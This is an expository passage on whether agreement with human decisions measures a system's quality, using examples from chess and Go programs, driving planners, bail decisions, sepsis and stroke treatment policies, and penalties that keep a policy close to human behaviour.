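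Chess programs can also benefit from removing people's slips, as Goldberg's formulas did. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on games between players rated no higher than 1000. When it always favoured the moves to which it assigned the highest probability, it played at about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should win about 95% of the available points. Different weak players make different mistakes, so the most common move is often better than any one player's choice. The effect disappeared in a model trained on players rated up to 1500, apparently because their games were less varied.

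AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), learned Go only by playing against itself. For comparison, the researchers trained a similar network to predict expert players' moves. The human-trained network was better at predicting what professionals would play, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within 24 hours of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

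AlphaGo Zero started training with random moves. In the first hours, its strength and its agreement with professional players rose together. Agreement then levelled off at around half of all moves, while its strength kept increasing.

### Driving

Developers of self-driving cars test planners, the programs that choose a car's path, in two ways. An open-loop test gives the planner a recording of a human's drive and measures how far its planned path is from the human's. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives, usually in a simulator, and loses points for collisions, rule violations and lack of progress.

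Codevilla and colleagues compared the two methods in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) and found that planners with the same prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Dauner and colleagues found a sharper conflict on the nuPlan benchmark in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). Both scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. In the driving test, the surrounding traffic reacted to the car.

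| Planner | Closeness to the human's path | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human's recorded path | 100 | 80 |
| PDM-Open, which learned from human drives | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid, which combines rules and learning | 84 | 92 |
| PDM-Closed, which follows rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM, a simpler rule-based planner | 38 | 77 |

Even a perfect copy of the human's path scored only 80, because the simulated traffic no longer behaved as it had in the recording. PDM-Hybrid did well on both measures because rules determined the first two seconds of its plan and the learned component adjusted only the later part. The car made a new plan before reaching that part, so the learned component raised the agreement score without affecting how the car drove.

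Open-loop scores can also be high because most driving is easy to predict. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that relied on information such as the car's own speed and recent movement, without cameras. It scored about as well as leading systems on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in which cars mostly go straight ahead. Jia and colleagues then tested this planner on harder routes in Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark they introduced in 2024. It strayed 3.6 metres from the reference path on average and completed none of the routes successfully.

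So a large distance from the reference path did identify a very bad planner, but among better planners distance was misleading. On the same benchmark, the planner UniAD stayed within 0.7 metres of the path on average but completed only 16% of the routes, while another, TCP, strayed 1.7 metres and completed 30%.

Small departures can matter a lot in driving because each decision affects the next situation. Suppose a planner makes the right choice at 99% of the moments in a set of recordings, and a drive consists of 100 such moments. If its errors had no further consequences, it would average one per drive. But an error might take the car somewhere the recordings never covered, such as halfway into another lane. If the planner then chose wrongly at every remaining moment, it would average 37 errors per drive.

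This is called compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave a limit on how bad it can get:

J(copy) ≤ J(human) + T² · ε

J is the total cost of a drive, T is the number of decisions and ε is the copy's error rate in situations the human encountered. In the worst case, doubling the length of a drive quadruples the extra cost. An open-loop test cannot detect this because it returns the car to the human's position before each plan. One remedy is to let the copy drive during training and ask a person what it should have done in the situations it reached.

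A model trained to copy human decisions can also learn the wrong reason for them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on recordings that show the light can predict braking very well by braking whenever the light is on. When the model drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it may fail to brake for a pedestrian. Hiding the dashboard from the model would lower its agreement with the recordings but make it drive more safely.

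Cao and colleagues, in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), improved on earlier open-loop tests by also testing planners from positions near the human's path and scoring the quality of their plans. These scores explained about 80% of the variance in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop method.

### When agreement stops tracking quality

Across these cases, agreement was most informative about systems that were much worse than the people they copy. It identified the weakest driving planner and rose with AlphaGo Zero's strength in the first hours of training. It became less useful as systems approached or passed human level.

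Arithmetic explains why. The referral clinic's doctors are right in 94% of cases. If a system makes its errors independently of theirs and is right in 70% of cases, about 87% of its disagreements with the doctors are its own mistakes. That share falls to half at 94% accuracy and to about 14% at 99%, with the doctors wrong in the rest. A manager who tried to eliminate disagreements would therefore mostly correct errors in the 70% system, but would mostly add errors to the 99% system.

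Agreement can fail as a measure earlier than this, as it did in driving. UniAD and TCP were both far from competent, yet distance from the reference path still ranked them in the wrong order. The clinic calculation treats each decision as separate, which is reasonable for a single referral but less safe for a course of cancer treatment, where the first decision determines which options remain for the second.

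## Can past records show whether a departure from the human decision was right?

Patient records are of limited use for judging whether a system was right to depart from a doctor's decision, because they contain only the result of what the doctor did. If the doctor sent a patient home and the system would have referred her, the record doesn't show what a specialist would have found.

Off-policy evaluation is meant to fill this gap by using records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how another would perform. It works well for some departures from human decisions and hardly at all for others, depending largely on how far the new policy is from what people did.

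### Outcomes that nobody saw

Suppose a specialist must see a patient before the referral clinic can learn whether the patient needed one. The clinic then has this information for the 100 patients its clinicians referred, but not for the 900 they sent home.

Systems C and D each disagree with the clinicians about 60 patients. C is always right, while D disagrees only where the clinicians were right. In 30 of each system's disagreements, the clinicians referred a patient whom the system would have sent home. The specialists found that none of C's 30 patients needed the appointment and all of D's did. The clinic can therefore use the specialists' findings to tell C from D, which it couldn't do with the agreement rate or kappa.

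In the other 30 disagreements, the system would have referred someone whom the clinicians sent home, so the clinic has no findings to check. A third system might match C on the first 30 patients but refer 30 healthy people instead of the 30 whom the clinicians missed. It would make 60 errors but look as good as C on these records.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces it to evaluation data that come from the same decision system people want to improve.

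Bail hearings are a well-known case. *Psychological AI* explains that after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial or to set bail, which often means jail for people too poor to pay. The court finds out whether a defendant would come back for trial only if he is released. The judge saw the defendant in person and may have noticed something that is not in the file, so an evaluator could be wrong to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age, charge and criminal record.

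Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues found a way around this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of judges in New York City. Cases there go largely to whichever judge is on duty, so judges see similar defendants, but some release many more than others.

In an invented example of this comparison, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss their court date. A strict judge releases 80, and 15 miss it. The researcher has the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants for jail. The outcomes of all 90 are known, so the researcher doesn't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. If seven of those ten missed court, then 11 of the remaining 80 did. The algorithm has released as many people as the strict judge, from a comparable group, with 11 missed court dates instead of 15.

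Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found that stricter judges had not simply jailed the riskiest of the defendants whom lenient judges would have released, so an algorithm that jailed the riskiest first could have done better than they did.

The method only tests an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judge, so it can't show whether releasing someone the lenient judge jailed would have been a mistake. A judge may also care about things other than missed court dates, such as a defendant's job or children. A clinic could use the same method if its patients see whichever doctor is on duty and some doctors refer more than others. D'Amour describes more rigorous methods for selective labels, which Ben-Michael and colleagues developed and tried on criminal justice data.

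### Reweighting the patients

Sometimes the outcome is on record whatever people decided. For example, hospital records usually show which patients died, whether or not they were given a particular drug. But the records don't include a group of patients treated the way the new policy would treat them. Importance sampling constructs such a group from the records by giving some patients more weight than others.

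Suppose doctors give a drug to 70% of patients of a certain type, and a new policy would give it to 90%. On a ten-point health scale, the treated patients average 8 and the untreated patients average 5, so the overall average under the doctors' policy is 7.1. To estimate the average under the new policy, each treated patient gets a weight of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and each untreated patient gets 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. Out of every 100 patients, the 70 treated ones then count as 90 and the 30 untreated ones count as 10, which gives an estimate of 7.7.

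The estimate is right only if the treated and untreated patients were alike in everything else that affects their health. If the doctors gave the drug mainly to fitter patients, 7.7 is too high.

When a patient's care involves several decisions, the weight is a product with one factor for each:

w_n = ∏ π_e(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)

V = (1/N) · Σ w_n · R_n

Here a_t is the treatment that patient n received at step t, and s_t is the patient's recorded condition then. π_e is the probability of that treatment under the new policy, and π_b is its probability under the doctors' policy, which has to be estimated from the records. R_n is the patient's final result, N is the number of patients, and V is the estimated value of the new policy.

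Many systems recommend exactly one treatment in each situation, so π_e is 1 for that treatment and 0 for every other. A single mismatch makes the product zero and removes the patient from the estimate, leaving only patients whose doctors chose the recommended treatment at every step.

This quickly reduces the number of usable records. If doctors match the system 80% of the time, independently at each step, only 5.5% of patients with 13 decisions remain, even though 80% agreement would be high compared with most of the tumour-board figures. If they match it 60% of the time, 0.13% remain.

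The patients who remain can also have very unequal weights. Statisticians summarise this with the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ w_n)² / Σ w_n²

If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4, and the estimate depends mostly on what happened to that one patient.

### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tried these methods on the records of 19,275 patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Doctors in intensive care treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, giving 25 possible combinations for each four-hour period. They used reinforcement learning, a method that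 searches for the sequence of decisions with the best long-run result, to find a policy that would keep more patients alive.

They tested the policy on 3,855 patients whose data the algorithm had not been trained on. On average, only 25 of them had received the recommended treatment throughout. These patients' stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay leaves fewer chances for the treatment to differ from the recommendation.

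The poor match between this policy and the doctors' decisions was only part of the problem. The researchers also tested a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment for patients in a similar condition. No fixed policy could match the doctors more closely, yet this one left only 167 patients. These counts include every patient with a weight above zero, so the effective sample size by the formula above would be no higher and probably lower.

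With so few patients, the estimates were close to useless. The scale ran from −100, if everyone died, to 100, if everyone survived, but the basic method gave values many orders of magnitude outside that range. A common remedy is to divide by the total weight instead of the number of patients, which keeps the estimates realistic but introduces some bias. One such method, which also relied partly on a predictive model, scored the learned policy higher than the doctors, but that lead disappeared when the model was removed.

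The version without the model also ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above every other policy, including the doctors' own. The policy's score came only from patients who had never received either treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. Reweighting couldn't correct this, because the records contained hardly any very sick patients who had gone untreated.

Because of the same shortage, the algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat these patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the data link aggressive treatment with poor outcomes. The data include almost no cases in which doctors withheld treatment, and the algorithm rated that option higher.

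Gottesman and colleagues also found that the learned policy depended on arbitrary choices. To simplify the records, they sorted patients' conditions into 100 groups. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. When policies recommend different treatments for the same patient, at most one can be the best, and 25 matching patients are far too few to identify it.

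### Why patients did better where doctors matched the system

A simpler test uses no weights. It compares the dose each patient received with the dose the system would have given, then checks whether patients with smaller differences were more likely to survive. Researchers call the resulting graph a U-curve because mortality is often lowest where the difference is zero and rises on both sides.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues reported such a pattern for moderately ill patients and took it as a sign of their policy's "potential validity". The pattern did not hold for the sickest patients, and the researchers advised against relying on the policy for that group.

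Even if patients do best when their doctors happen to follow the system, following it more often may not help. Gottesman and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2017 paper, drew the same graph for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never gave any treatment. Both produced the same U-shape as the system, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

The never-treat policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the difference between its recommendation and the doctor's dose is the doctor's dose itself. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, and sicker patients die more often. Mortality is therefore lowest where the doctor gave nothing, which counts as agreeing with the policy.

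The other policies behaved similarly because of how the researchers had divided up the doses. One level was no drug, and the other four each covered a quarter of the doses that doctors had given. Most of those doses were small and a few were very large, so every level except the highest was close to zero on the scale of the graph. Even a random policy picks the highest level of a drug only one time in five. An invented example shows the effect:

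| Patients | Dose given | Mortality | Difference from "never treat" | Difference from "always give 0.1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 0 | 5% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Moderately ill | 0.2 | 15% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Severely ill | 5 | 40% | 5 | 4.9 |

Both policies seem to do well where the difference is small and badly where it is large, although neither uses any information about the patient. The Watson survival comparisons had the same weakness.

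### A stroke policy whose advantage disappeared

Newer studies have larger data sets but not necessarily more usable patients. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used data on 44,894 patients from a South Korean registry to study drugs that prevent further clots after a stroke. It covered six treatment options and only two decision points, the first days in hospital and discharge. The effective sample size for the learned policy was still about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total. Doctors rarely chose some of the options, so the few patients who received them could have very large weights.

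Rhee therefore used fitted Q-evaluation instead, which trains a model to predict the eventual result of following a given policy from each situation. This method uses data from every patient, but its predictions are guesses wherever doctors rarely did what the policy recommends.

The policy's reward, the score it was meant to maximise, came mainly from a seven-point disability scale three months after the stroke. By this standard the policy seemed slightly better than the doctors. Adding a penalty for early deterioration made the advantage larger and statistically much stronger. Rhee then changed the reward to measure how much better or worse each patient did than a model predicted from their condition on admission.

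| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| Same, with a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Disability at three months, compared with prediction | 0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| Disability and early deterioration, both compared with prediction | 0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| Disability at one year | 0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
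| Disability at one year, compared with prediction | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

One point on the disability scale equals 0.167 in these units, so even the largest gain is less than a tenth of a point.

An accurate evaluation should have given the same gain with and without the prediction. For any one patient, subtracting the prediction lowers every treatment's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which treatment is best or by how much. The one-year results are the clearest test because the two final rewards differ only in what Rhee subtracted. The gain vanished with the adjusted reward, and the confidence intervals do not overlap, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong. The unadjusted estimate is more likely to be wrong, because most of the variation in disability came from how ill patients were when they arrived, and a small error in accounting for this could easily exceed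 a small treatment effect. The three-month comparison is a weaker test because the adjusted reward also dropped a penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery.

Rhee, the preprint's only author, works for JLK, a medical AI company. The result does little to promote medical AI, but it comes from a single registry, and other researchers need permission to use the data. Rhee also acknowledges that the adjustment might hide up to about a quarter of a real benefit. Allowing for that would raise the three-month gain to about 0.0045, still tiny. The doctors in these specialist hospitals mostly followed treatment guidelines, so there may have been little room for improvement.

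### Agreement in other 2026 studies

Some recent papers still use agreement with doctors as evidence about a policy, and it is easy to read either high or low agreement as favourable. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, compares a new learning method with a standard one on sepsis records. The new method's policy matched doctors less often overall (64.2% compared with 68.7%) but more often in the last steps of treatment (86.4% compared with 75.0%). The paper presents the first result as a sign of active improvement and the second as a sign of safety, but neither shows whether patients would have done better under the new policy.

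Wanjari also reports that the new policy's decisions have a higher estimated value than the doctors', but the estimate comes from the learning algorithm itself. In the stroke study, Rhee found that values estimated this way were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) used the records of 47,144 intensive care stays to train two dosing policies, one to reduce only pain and the other to reduce both pain and deaths. Patients were slightly more likely to die when doctors' doses agreed more closely with the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.119), and less likely to die when the doses agreed more closely with the other policy (−0.316).

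These correlations may reflect the patients' health more than the quality of the policies. The pain-only policy tended to recommend the doses that doctors give to people with many other illnesses, while the other policy moved away from those doses. People with many other illnesses are more likely to die whatever dose they receive, which could make agreement with the first policy look dangerous and agreement with the second look safe. Romero-Hernández and Camara say that their results show association, not causation, and leave off-policy evaluation to future work.

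The most careful of these studies, *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to read discharge summaries and score how well each patient's treatment had gone, then trained a policy to achieve high scores. It tested whether patients did worse when their doctors departed further from the policy, after adjusting for age, other illnesses and several measures of how ill the patient was at the start. The odds of death were about 60% higher for each standard deviation of distance from the policy. Patients whose doctors stayed closer to it also came off life support sooner.

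A random policy showed only weak and inconsistent associations with patients' outcomes, which partly answers the objection to U-curves. But the study did not test a policy that never treats anyone, which would have been a harder comparison. Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start also doesn't account for those who got worse over the next two days. Their doctors would have raised doses and so moved away from any policy that favours modest ones. The study's results fit this explanation, since doses of both fluids and vasopressors were much larger when treatment was further from the policy. Tan and colleagues describe their results as "evidence of clinical alignment rather than policy optimality", which is fair if "alignment" means only that patients tended to do better when their doctors acted like the policy.

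### The case for staying close

Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers working with hospital records to consider only treatments that doctors have actually used, and policies similar to what doctors already do. They also suggest policies that assign some probability to several treatments instead of always recommending one, because more of the recorded patients then count toward the evaluation.

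The arithmetic supports this advice. Suppose doctors give a drug 70% of the time at every step, whatever the patient's condition. The table shows the share of records that would in effect inform the estimate for policies that give the drug more or less often.

| How often the new policy gives the drug | Effective share after one decision | Effective share after 13 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (same as the doctors) | 100% | 100% |
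| 75% | 99% | 86% |
| 90% | 84% | 10% |
| 100% | 70% | 1% |
| 0% | 30% | 0.00002% |

A hospital with 4,000 patients could learn a lot about a policy that gives the drug 75% of the time, but it would have only about 40 patients' worth of evidence on always giving the drug and essentially none on never giving it.

A policy close to the doctors' is easier to evaluate, whether it is better or worse than theirs. In the earlier single-decision example, treated patients averaged 8 on the health scale and untreated patients averaged 5. If the drug caused that difference, giving it to everyone would raise the average from 7.1 to 8, while giving it to 75% would raise it only to 7.25. Treating 75% is easier to check because it is closer to what the doctors did, but it is the worse of the two policies. Similarly, System C's 30 extra referrals are all correct, but the clinic can't confirm this from its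 records, which contain no specialist's findings for those patients.

Staying close to doctors' decisions also limits the error that unrecorded differences between patients can cause, because the estimate cannot move far from the results doctors actually achieved. But the estimated gain will usually be small too, so those differences could still account for all of it.

A hospital can change its current practice in small steps. It could raise the share of patients who receive the drug from 70% to 75%, record the results and use them to evaluate the next change. This takes time, and it never tests a policy that would be good only if adopted all at once. But each step produces evidence that the old records did not contain.

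Many developers train systems to stay close to recorded decisions, partly because there is little evidence about other decisions. Such a system may recommend what the doctors did because their decision was better or because there was too little data on the alternative, and its recommendation looks the same in both cases.

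## How does a penalty for departing from human decisions change a system's choices?

Since the result of a decision is usually uncertain, a system with a deviation penalty maximises expected utility minus the penalty:

score = E[U] − λ · D

E[U] is the system's expected utility, and λ is again the penalty weight. D measures the departure from the human decision. It may be a fixed amount for any departure, the squared distance between two numbers such as doses, or the KL divergence between two policies. These measures can lead to very different decisions in the same case.

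### A fixed charge for every departure

Suppose that in the referral clinic, a missed referral lowers utility by 10 units and an unnecessary one lowers it by 1. If a patient has a probability p of needing a specialist, referring them raises expected utility by 10p − (1 − p), or 11p − 1, compared with not referring them. A system with no penalty therefore refers everyone whose p is above 1/11, or about 0.09.

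Now suppose any departure from the clinician's decision costs λ = 2. If the clinician said no, the system refers the patient only when 11p − 1 is more than 2, which means p is above 0.27. If the clinician said yes, the system always refers, because sending the patient home would have to save more than 2 units and avoiding an unnecessary referral saves only 1.

| λ | Overrules a "no" when p is above | Overrules a "yes" when p is below |
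|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.27 | never |
| 5 | 0.55 | never |
| 10 | never | never |

The penalty is the same whether the system adds a referral or removes one, but its effect is uneven because the system treats one error as worse than the other. At any weight from 1 up to 10, the system can add referrals but never remove one. A manager who introduced the penalty to keep the clinic's practice stable might be surprised to see referrals only go up.

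A fixed penalty also blocks changes with small estimated gains and allows those with large ones, even when the large estimates are wrong. Suppose clinicians send home 100 patients who each have a 20% chance of needing a specialist. Referring them would save 1.2 units per patient, which is less than the penalty, so the system doesn't change the decisions and the clinic loses 120 units. Now suppose the system estimates another patient's risk at 40% when the true risk is 2%. The estimated gain of 3.4 units exceeds the penalty, so the system overrules the clinician and makes a referral that is probably unnecessary. The penalty makes sense only if the system's large estimated gains are more reliable than its small ones.

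### Squared distance

For a decision such as a drug dose, D can be the squared distance between the system's choice d and the human choice h. Suppose the system estimates that the best dose is u, and that utility falls with the square of the distance from u:

score(d) = −(d − u)² − λ(d − h)²

The score is highest where its slope is zero, which gives a weighted average of the two doses:

d = (u + λh) / (1 + λ)

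If the system estimates 10 mg and the doctor chose 4 mg, the result is 7 mg when λ is 1 and 5.5 mg when λ is 3. The system still makes small corrections, though at a reduced size, whereas the fixed penalty blocks them completely. The penalty rises steeply for large departures, quadrupling when the distance from the doctor's dose doubles.

An average can be worse than either of the choices it combines. Suppose the system plans to pass 1.5 metres to the left of a branch in the road, and the human driver passed 1.5 metres to the right of it. With λ = 1, the formula gives the midpoint, so the car would hit the branch.

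The formula fails here because utility doesn't fall smoothly on either side of the best path. But even a system that detects the branch can hit it if λ is high and human drivers take different paths. Suppose half of the recorded drivers went left and half went right. Their average squared distance from the car is 4.5 if it takes either side, but only 2.25 if it goes down the middle, where nobody drove. If hitting the branch lowers utility by 9 units, a system choosing between left, right and straight ahead will hit it whenever λ is above 4.

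### A penalty on the whole policy

KL divergence avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities of options, not the distances between them. Let h(d) now be the probability that people choose option d, and π(d) the probability that the system does. The system maximises:

Σ π(d) · U(d) − λ · Σ π(d) · log(π(d) / h(d))

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one option to another cannot raise the score. The slope with respect to π(d) must therefore be the same number, c, for every option:

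U(d) − λ · (log(π(d) / h(d)) + 1) = c

Solving for π(d), and scaling the results so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives:

π(d) ∝ h(d) · exp(U(d) / λ)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same proof for language models. The system starts from the human policy and multiplies each option's probability by a factor that grows with the option's utility.

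Suppose people choose the better of two options only 10% of the time, and it is worth 1 unit more than the other. The odds in the human policy are 1 to 9, and the system multiplies them by exp(1/λ):

| λ | How often the system chooses the better option |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

The result also depends on how often people chose the better option. If they chose it once in 1,000 cases, the system would choose it only 5% of the time at λ = 0.25. If they never chose it, the system would never choose it at any λ above zero, however good it was.

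If the human policy came first in the divergence instead, the system in the 10% example would choose the better option 32% of the time at λ = 1 and 78% at λ = 0.25, and it could use options that people never choose.

For doses, a KL penalty can amount to a squared-distance penalty that weakens as doctors' doses vary more. If the doctors' doses and the system's both follow bell curves with standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their averages divided by 2σ². The penalty for a 4 mg departure is then 2λ if σ is 2 mg, but only 0.5λ if σ is 4 mg. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses a similar relation to turn a KL limit on a robot's policy into a limit on how far its average action can be from a person's.

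### What λ expresses, and how developers set it

The less reliable the utility estimate, the larger the penalty weight λ should be. With squared distance, the best λ can be calculated exactly, at least in a simple case. Suppose the system's dose estimates miss the best dose by random errors with a standard deviation of 3 mg, and the doctors' doses miss it by independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 mg. The most accurate combination weights each dose by the inverse of its error variance. This is the weighted average from before, with λ = 3²/2² = 2.25. Its typical error is about 1.7 mg, smaller than that of the doctors or the system alone. If the system's own error fell to 1 mg, λ should fall to 0.25.

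This is the basic reason to expect a moderate penalty to work better than both pure copying and pure optimisation. The benefit shrinks if the system and the doctors tend to make the same errors.

Distrust of departures from human decisions is especially reasonable in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything out. Fujimoto and Gu (2021) explain in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* that such algorithms poorly estimate the value of actions missing from the data, then learn to prefer the ones they overestimate. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same warning about treatments that the records barely cover.

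Developers rarely know the size of the errors, so they usually try several values of λ and keep the one that works best. Each value produces a different policy, which is easy to test in a game or a simulator. In a hospital, developers have to evaluate each policy from records made under the doctors' policy.

The influence of λ also depends on the units of utility. If a hospital measured utility in days of life instead of years, the numbers would be 365 times as large and the same λ would have far less influence. Fujimoto and Gu therefore scale the penalty to the average size of the utility estimates. They put the weight on utility instead of on the penalty, so a larger weight means less copying. In the notation used here, their method sets λ to the average absolute utility estimate divided by 2.5.

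Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from the risk a user is willing to accept. Their method uses data from a reference policy known to be safe to calculate how far a new policy can depart from it without exceeding that risk. Hospital managers could debate an acceptable rate of harm much more easily than a value of λ. They would still need a safe reference policy and data that record the relevant harms.

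A developer can also limit the system's options instead of using a weight. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes a policy built from the treatments that doctors most often choose for patients in each condition, optionally using outcomes to decide among them. The system then cannot choose a treatment that doctors hardly ever use, however high its estimate.

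### Chess, Go and Diplomacy

Games provide some of the clearest evidence that a moderate penalty helps. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) added search to programs that only copied human moves, including the chess program Maia. Search looks ahead at possible continuations and estimates how well each would turn out. A setting controls how strongly the search favours moves to which the original program gives a high probability, and has much the same effect as a KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of human moves that the programs predicted correctly.

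| Pull towards the human model | Chess players rated about 1100 | Chess players rated about 1900 | Go professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only, no search | 51.1 | 53.2 | 57.8 |
| 10 | 51.2 | 53.6 | 58.1 |
| 5 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 58.3 |
| 2 | 50.8 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| 1 | 49.5 | 53.8 | 58.1 |
| 0.5 | 47.4 | 52.4 | 57.1 |

Up to a point, a program that looks ahead predicts strong players' moves better than one that only copies people, because strong players look ahead too. The penalty that gave the best predictions was weaker for stronger chess players, who presumably plan more deeply. Prediction improved by at most about one percentage point, but the program became much stronger. At some settings, it won more than 90% of its games against the version that only copied, while also predicting human moves better.

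The researchers then turned to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and move at the same time. Players often need each other's support to succeed. In the "no-press" version used here, they cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. The new method, piKL, subtracts an explicit KL penalty from each player's expected score.

With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as a program that copied them, and scored 1.4 times as much as that program when playing against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search with no penalty and predicted human moves better. In games among a mixed group of programs, this version averaged 32.9% of the points. The copying program averaged 7.9%, too far behind for chance to explain, while a similar search with no penalty averaged 31.3%, close enough that the difference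 could be due to chance.

A penalty for departing from human decisions can make a Diplomacy program stronger because the value of a move depends on what the other players do. A program that learns by playing copies of itself may develop conventions that no human shares, which makes its utility estimates wrong for games against people, even though they are accurate for games against itself. In chess, a program can become superhuman without any human data because a sound strategy does not rely on the opponent's cooperation.

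*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) builds on piKL to create an agent called Diplodocus. It replaces the single λ with a range of values, since some players stick closely to common human moves and others calculate more. While planning, Diplodocus assumes every player's λ comes from this range, but it then plays with a low λ itself. It therefore uses the human policy mainly to predict other players and is fairly free to depart from it in its own moves.

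The researchers tested two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, and all players were anonymous. Among the 48 participants who played more than two games, the two versions had the highest average scores. They ranked first and third on Elo, a rating that accounts for opponents' strength.

Decision support often has the same feature. A treatment plan may depend on what nurses, surgeons and the patient will do next. A plan that would be best if everyone behaved as the system assumed can fail on a ward where people work differently, so the human policy helps predict what people will do even when it isn't a good guide to the best decision.

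### Thirty minutes of human driving

Drivers also rely on shared conventions. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated cars by having copies of one policy drive among each other. They deliberately kept the reward simple, giving 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't favour ordinary driving, so a car could in principle learn to reach its destination in reverse.

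The researchers trained a separate model to copy a small amount of human driving and penalised the policy for its KL divergence from that model, with the human model as the first argument. They tested the cars in 10,000 new scenes among replayed human traffic.

| Training | Human data | Trips completed safely | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, with further training in simulation | 52 days | 65.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
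| Self-play, no penalty | none | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of human data, the penalty cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but cars left the road more often and the share of trips completed safely hardly changed. With ten minutes of data, fewer trips ended safely than with no penalty, probably because the human model was too poor to be a useful guide. The overall benefit is clearer with 30 hours of data, but it is still only about one percentage point.

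Whether the penalty was worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of failure is. A collision with another car is often worse than leaving the road, but the reward counted them equally. The replayed traffic also could not react to the car, so the test shows how well the policy fits in with recorded human driving, not how people would respond to it.

### Learning from fixed records

Fujimoto and Gu tested a squared-distance penalty on simulated walking and running robots. Their method, TD3+BC, adds one term to an existing algorithm, TD3. With the weight moved to the penalty, as in *Improving TD3-BC* (2022), the policy maximises:

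Q(s, d) − λ · (d − a)²

Here s is the robot's situation, a is the action in the records, d is the action the policy would take, and Q is the estimated long-run utility of taking it. TD3 already has some protection against overestimating an action's value because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it makes two estimates and uses the smaller one.

The researchers used 15 sets of records, which ranged from random movements to expert performance. Pure copying scored 595 points in total and TD3+BC scored 979, about the same as the best of the more complicated methods they tested. Copying did nearly as well as TD3+BC on some of the expert records but much worse when the recorded behaviour was mediocre. On one set of mediocre walking records, it scored 11 and TD3+BC scored 80.

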